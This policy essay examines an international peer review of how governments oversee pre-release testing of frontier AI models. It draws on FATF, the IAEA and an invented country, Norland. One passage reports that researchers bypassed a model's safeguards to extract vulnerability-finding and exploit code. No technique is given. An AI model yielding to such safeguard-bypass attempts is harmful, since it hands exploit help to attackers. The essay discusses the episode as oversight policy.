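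The forum would also admit any state that hosts a developer whose computing exceeds a certain threshold. SCSP wants China to join partly to stop it from organising a rival group with different rules.

Large developers would be full voting members. Governments together would have twice as many votes as the companies, and each government's share would depend mainly on how many companies its country hosts. A country with half of the companies would get roughly half of the governments' votes, or a third of the total, and its companies would hold another sixth. That government and its companies could therefore control nearly half the votes on the standards for their own review. In the OECD bribery group, by contrast, a reviewed state can't block its own report.

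The comparison with FATF also makes SCSP's expectation about markets look stronger than it is. Unlike a bank with foreign customers, a hospital or software company that buys an AI service has no duty to ask how well the developer is supervised by its government.

### An "IAEA for AI"

Some public figures, including OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, have suggested the IAEA as a model. They usually mean its safeguards inspections, not its voluntary peer missions. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil, 2024) examines how the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) have dealt with states that broke the rules.

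The main argument for such an agency is that it would give governments evidence from a body they trust. After whistleblowers revealed Iran's secret nuclear programme, IAEA inspectors found that Iran had violated the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their findings led to UN sanctions and eventually to the nuclear deal that took effect in 2016. The OPCW can also send inspectors to a suspected site within 12 hours of giving notice, which is much faster than any peer review.

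But neither agency can enforce its findings. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, which badly weakened the deal. In 2021 the OPCW suspended some of Syria's rights as a member, but Russia protected Syria from tougher measures in the Security Council. Wasil concludes that inspection bodies provide useful verification but depend on the great powers to act on what they find.

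Another difficulty with copying the IAEA is that under the Non-Proliferation Treaty it inspects only states without nuclear weapons, as Trager and colleagues point out. An AI agency built the same way would inspect every country except those with the strongest models. Foreign inspectors inside leading companies could also learn how to build better models, which is why Trager and colleagues would leave company inspections to national regulators.

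A peer review would be weaker than an inspectorate because it would have no right of entry. But governments could start one without first agreeing on which violations are serious enough to refer to the Security Council.

### What the testing institutes already do together

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the European Union, already cooperate through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China isn't a member. The network began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It took its present name in December 2025, when Britain became its coordinator, according to *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

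Members of the network (NAAIMES) have tested models together. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (NAAIMES, 2025) describes an exercise led by Singapore, Japan and Britain on whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (NAAIMES, 2025) reports on tests of AI agents for fraud, cyber risks and leaks of sensitive information, led by the same three countries. The institutes therefore have staff who know one another and have run the same tests.

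They have also agreed on some principles for testing. The British AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight. For instance, testers should state their purpose in advance and report their methods so that others can repeat the work. But the members hadn't agreed on how much testers should disclose or how standardised their reports should be. A peer review would have to settle both questions.

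The network published its first shared guidance, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026. It explains how to choose and run tests that a computer can grade, mostly of what a model can do. It leaves out attempts to break a model's safeguards, tests of agents, and studies of whether a model helps people do things they otherwise couldn't. The omitted tests cover much of what a government would want to know before a model is released. The guidance also doesn't explain how to interpret the results.

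The network's members test models and do not review one another's governments. A peer review could use their experts and methods, but it would need a separate mandate to ask why a regulator had let a company release a model. The American government might resist that. The US standards agency, NIST (2026), promised that its AI centre would "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

### An imagined review of one government

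The following illustrative review uses an invented country, Norland, and invented figures. Norland has two frontier developers, an AI regulator and a public testing institute. It has joined eleven other states in a peer review of how governments oversee testing before release.

The members begin by agreeing on a standard with four requirements. First, each developer must give an independent tester access to a new frontier model at least 30 days before anyone else outside the company can use it. Any model with a new version number counts as new. Second, the regulator must be able to postpone a release. Third, the regulator must keep a record of every test. Fourth, the tester must meet conditions like those in AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories. A developer may not own the tester, give it other significant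 business or make its pay depend on what it finds.

Norland then submits its evidence, a list of the 14 models that its developers released in the past 18 months, with each model's test and release dates. The reviewers compare the list with the companies' public announcements and find that they released 17. The developers had treated the other three as minor updates and never told the regulator about them. The reviewers also invite confidential statements from company employees and ask other members' institutes what they know about the 17 models.

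Six reviewers from five countries visit Norland for eight working days. Two are testing specialists, two have worked for safety regulators in other industries, one is a lawyer and one is a security expert. Norland could reject individual reviewers before the visit. The reviewers read the regulator's files in a guarded room, interview officials and company staff separately, and watch the institute repeat two of its earlier tests, but they never handle the model weights.

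They find that the institute tested 11 of the 17 models before release, three afterwards and three not at all. It had the full 30 days in only four cases. In another case it warned of a serious weakness two days before the launch, and the regulator allowed it to go ahead without recording why.

Norland gets the top grade for its law, which meets all four requirements, but a low grade for compliance in practice, because only four of the 17 models had the full testing period that the law guarantees. The other members adopt the report, and Norland can correct errors but can't veto the text.

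The published version includes both grades and all the dates. It leaves out the test questions and the details of the weakness, but records how many passages the reviewers removed and at whose request. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that Canada's testing institute has argued for a similar balance, in which testers would be as open as possible about their methods and withhold only material that could help someone cause harm or spoil the test.

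Norland has six months to test the three missed models, guarantee the full 30 days and publish its reasons whenever it overrides a warning. If it fails, the other members' governments will stop buying new models from Norland's developers unless another member's institute has tested them. Developers can arrange such tests themselves, so they don't have to lose these sales because of their government's failure.

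For follow-up, the regulator sends the members new test and release dates every three months. Two reviewers return after a year, or sooner if there is a serious incident.

This review would catch a government that lets companies skip required tests. It would reveal much less about whether the tests could find a dangerous ability. It also wouldn't cover models that developers use only internally, and several recent incidents began with such models. The members could extend the standard to those models, but reviewers couldn't check Norland's list of them against public launches.

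### If the leading powers stay out

Norland joined voluntarily, but the United States and China might not join. Neither government signed the Paris declaration of November 2026, and the United States has twice missed its human rights review. The White House also hasn't published its framework for testing AI models. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that outsiders don't know whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with other governments. If it does, an American company willing to cooperate with foreign testers could still be unable to.

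The best reply to the objection that some states won't join is to start without them. Trager, Kreps and Harack, in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, suggest that a few major players could set the first standards and use trade to bring in the rest. FATF also began with a small group and later judged countries that had never joined. But that group included the United States and the other G7 economies, so it could threaten outsiders with the loss of something they needed.

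A group that the US and China did not join could still review its own members and require tests of any model its governments buy, wherever the developer is based. The tests would cover some American models, but the reviewers would learn little about how the US government oversees their developers.

The United States still takes part in some forums, however. It remained in the testing network and sent a delegation to the OECD bribery group even after it paused enforcement of its own bribery law. It would probably be more likely to join a technical review among institutes that already work together than a new political body. China doesn't belong to the network, so it would need another way to join the review.

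### Finding enough qualified reviewers

Few governments employ people who can test a frontier model, and companies want to hire the same people. Even the American government has struggled to maintain its testing centre. NetNewsLedger's *White House involvement raises questions about independence of U.S. AI testing* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing reports.

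Reviewing a government's oversight takes fewer specialist testers than testing every model would. In Norland, only two of the six reviewers were testers. Someone who has inspected an aviation regulator can tell whether officials keep proper records and use their powers. If each of the network's ten members were reviewed every two years, there would be five reviews a year. With six reviewers on each, every member would have to lend three people a year for a few weeks.

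That seems manageable, but the same small group of experts would keep reviewing one another, which could make them lenient. Reviewers from other safety regulators would help with this too, since their careers don't depend on the goodwill of AI institutes.

Smaller countries could get help. After a 2016 audit found problems in Kyrgyzstan's aviation oversight, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained officials there. Trager and colleagues also suggest that the international organisation they propose could monitor companies for any government that asked, leaving that government the power to punish violations. If Norland accepted this, its reviewers would partly be judging the organisation's work, so a different team would have to do the review.

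### Rivals and spies

A foreign expert who visits a country with frontier developers might learn information valuable to their own country. Trager and colleagues note that some states are believed to have used the IAEA to acquire technological secrets. They also think the great powers' interests diverge more over AI than they did over nuclear power, where the states with nuclear weapons all wanted to stop others from getting them.

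Their answer is to keep the international body away from the companies. The foreign reviewers inspect the national regulator, which inspects the developer and serves as what Trager and colleagues call a "firewall". The host can also reject particular reviewers and control what they take away, as governments do in the IAEA's security missions.

This protects secrets but gives reviewers less evidence. A regulator that wants to protect a successful national company can leave unfavorable material out of the file it shows them, so the reviewers in Norland also spoke to employees and watched the institute repeat its tests. A government that refused both could still take part, but the other members should give it a lower grade for practice, or no grade.

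Some secrets can make it hard even to write the standard. Suppose the rules apply to models trained with at least 10²⁴ calculations, a figure that Trager and colleagues use as an example. If a company finds a way to train the same model with a tenth of the computing, or 10²³ calculations, the rules would no longer cover it. Other governments would have to know about the discovery to correct the threshold, but the company's home government would want to keep it secret.

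The IAEA faced a similar problem with intelligence about secret nuclear sites. It let governments brief its director general and a few staff in private, and it punished leaks. A government could likewise recommend a lower threshold to a small technical panel without explaining the discovery behind it. Other governments would have to take the recommendation largely on trust, which rivals may be unwilling to do.

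### Reviews that take years

FATF takes about six years to review every country it covers, and the UN reviews each state's human rights record every four and a half years. A frontier developer might release several models between reviews, so a grade based on individual models would soon be out of date.

A review of the regulator goes out of date more slowly, because a regulator's staffing and use of its legal powers change less from month to month than the newest model's capabilities do. Norland's quarterly reports would also show a run of missed tests long before the next full review. ICAO can similarly demand information from a state between audits, and INPO, the American nuclear industry's review body, already collects data continuously from the plants it covers.

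Standards are harder to speed up. The testing network took 20 months from its founding to publish its first guidance, which doesn't cover agents, though the members now plan to work on them. A review would have to let a small technical group update test methods, with governments voting only on the main requirements. Otherwise a country could earn a good grade for running tests that no longer reveal much.

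### The American order of June 2026

The last objection is that nobody would punish a state for a bad rating. Governments fear how banks will react if FATF puts their country on its grey list, and AI has no equivalent of those banks. But in June 2026 the US government showed how quickly a state can penalize a developer.

On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5 for a small number of trusted cybersecurity partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had stronger safeguards. Three days later the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals, even those in the United States, from using either. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Kahn (2026) reported the shutdown that night in *Anthropic disables Fable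 and Mythos AI models*.

The government had learned that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. Anthropic replied that every other model it tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases.

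On 26 June the government let a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies use Mythos 5 again (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) describes a letter in which the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks and address them, work with the government on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick added that the controls could return if the company failed to do so.

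The order got results faster than any peer review could, but it had no published standard behind it. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the system "arbitrary" and suggests that the administration was using the law against a company it had been feuding with over military uses of AI. That motive is hard to prove, and the Amazon report gave the government a security reason to act. Outsiders can't tell a justified penalty from a political one without an agreed standard or a published assessment, and a peer review could supply both.

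The order is weaker evidence of what states could do to one another. Washington was punishing a company on its own territory, and a bad grade for its regulator from foreign reviewers would give it little reason to do the same. Other governments also saw how much they depended on American models when their citizens and companies lost access overnight. Some European lawmakers called the power to cut off access a "kill switch". A government that relies on American models will hesitate before banning them, which makes the United States harder to penalise than the order alone suggests.

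### Who else could impose a cost

Foreign governments, insurers and chip-producing countries have other ways to penalise weak oversight.

| Source of the cost | Who decides | What it could do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Procurement | Each government, for its own purchases | Make testing a condition of public contracts | Private customers may matter more to the developer |
| Insurance | Private insurers | Charge more for developers without independent tests | A country's grade reveals little about one company |
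| Market access | Countries with large markets | Keep untested models out | The country also loses the model |
| Chip exports | The few countries that control the supply | Limit the training of future models | Existing chips and published weights stay in use |

Procurement is the easiest place to start, because governments can set conditions for their own purchases without a treaty. It also allows a small penalty, since a government can refuse one untested model and keep buying the others. An import ban on everything made with a country's AI would be hard to sustain.

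The American nuclear industry's insurer could base premiums on INPO's grades because INPO graded individual plants. An insurer couldn't use a review of Norland's government to tell which of the country's two developers was more careful. It would need the test records for each developer, and the developers would have to want the insurance enough to share them.

Losing market access could cost a developer much more, especially if a market as large as the European Union's required proof of testing. World trade rules allow restrictions for safety, but a trade panel would ask whether a milder measure was reasonably available. Trager and colleagues think well-designed restrictions would probably pass. A ban on one untested model should be easier to defend than a ban on every product that used it.

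Restricting chip exports could put pressure on developers who release open-weight models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, points out that developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights. An order like the one in June couldn't have recalled such a model, but restricting chips could still slow the training of the next one.

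But the countries that control chips already restrict them for reasons unrelated to how well a buyer regulates AI. Trager and colleagues say that certification would probably be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient. Even if China improved its oversight, accepted foreign reviewers and earned a good grade, the United States might still refuse to sell it the best chips. The prospect of buying chips would then give China little reason to accept the review.
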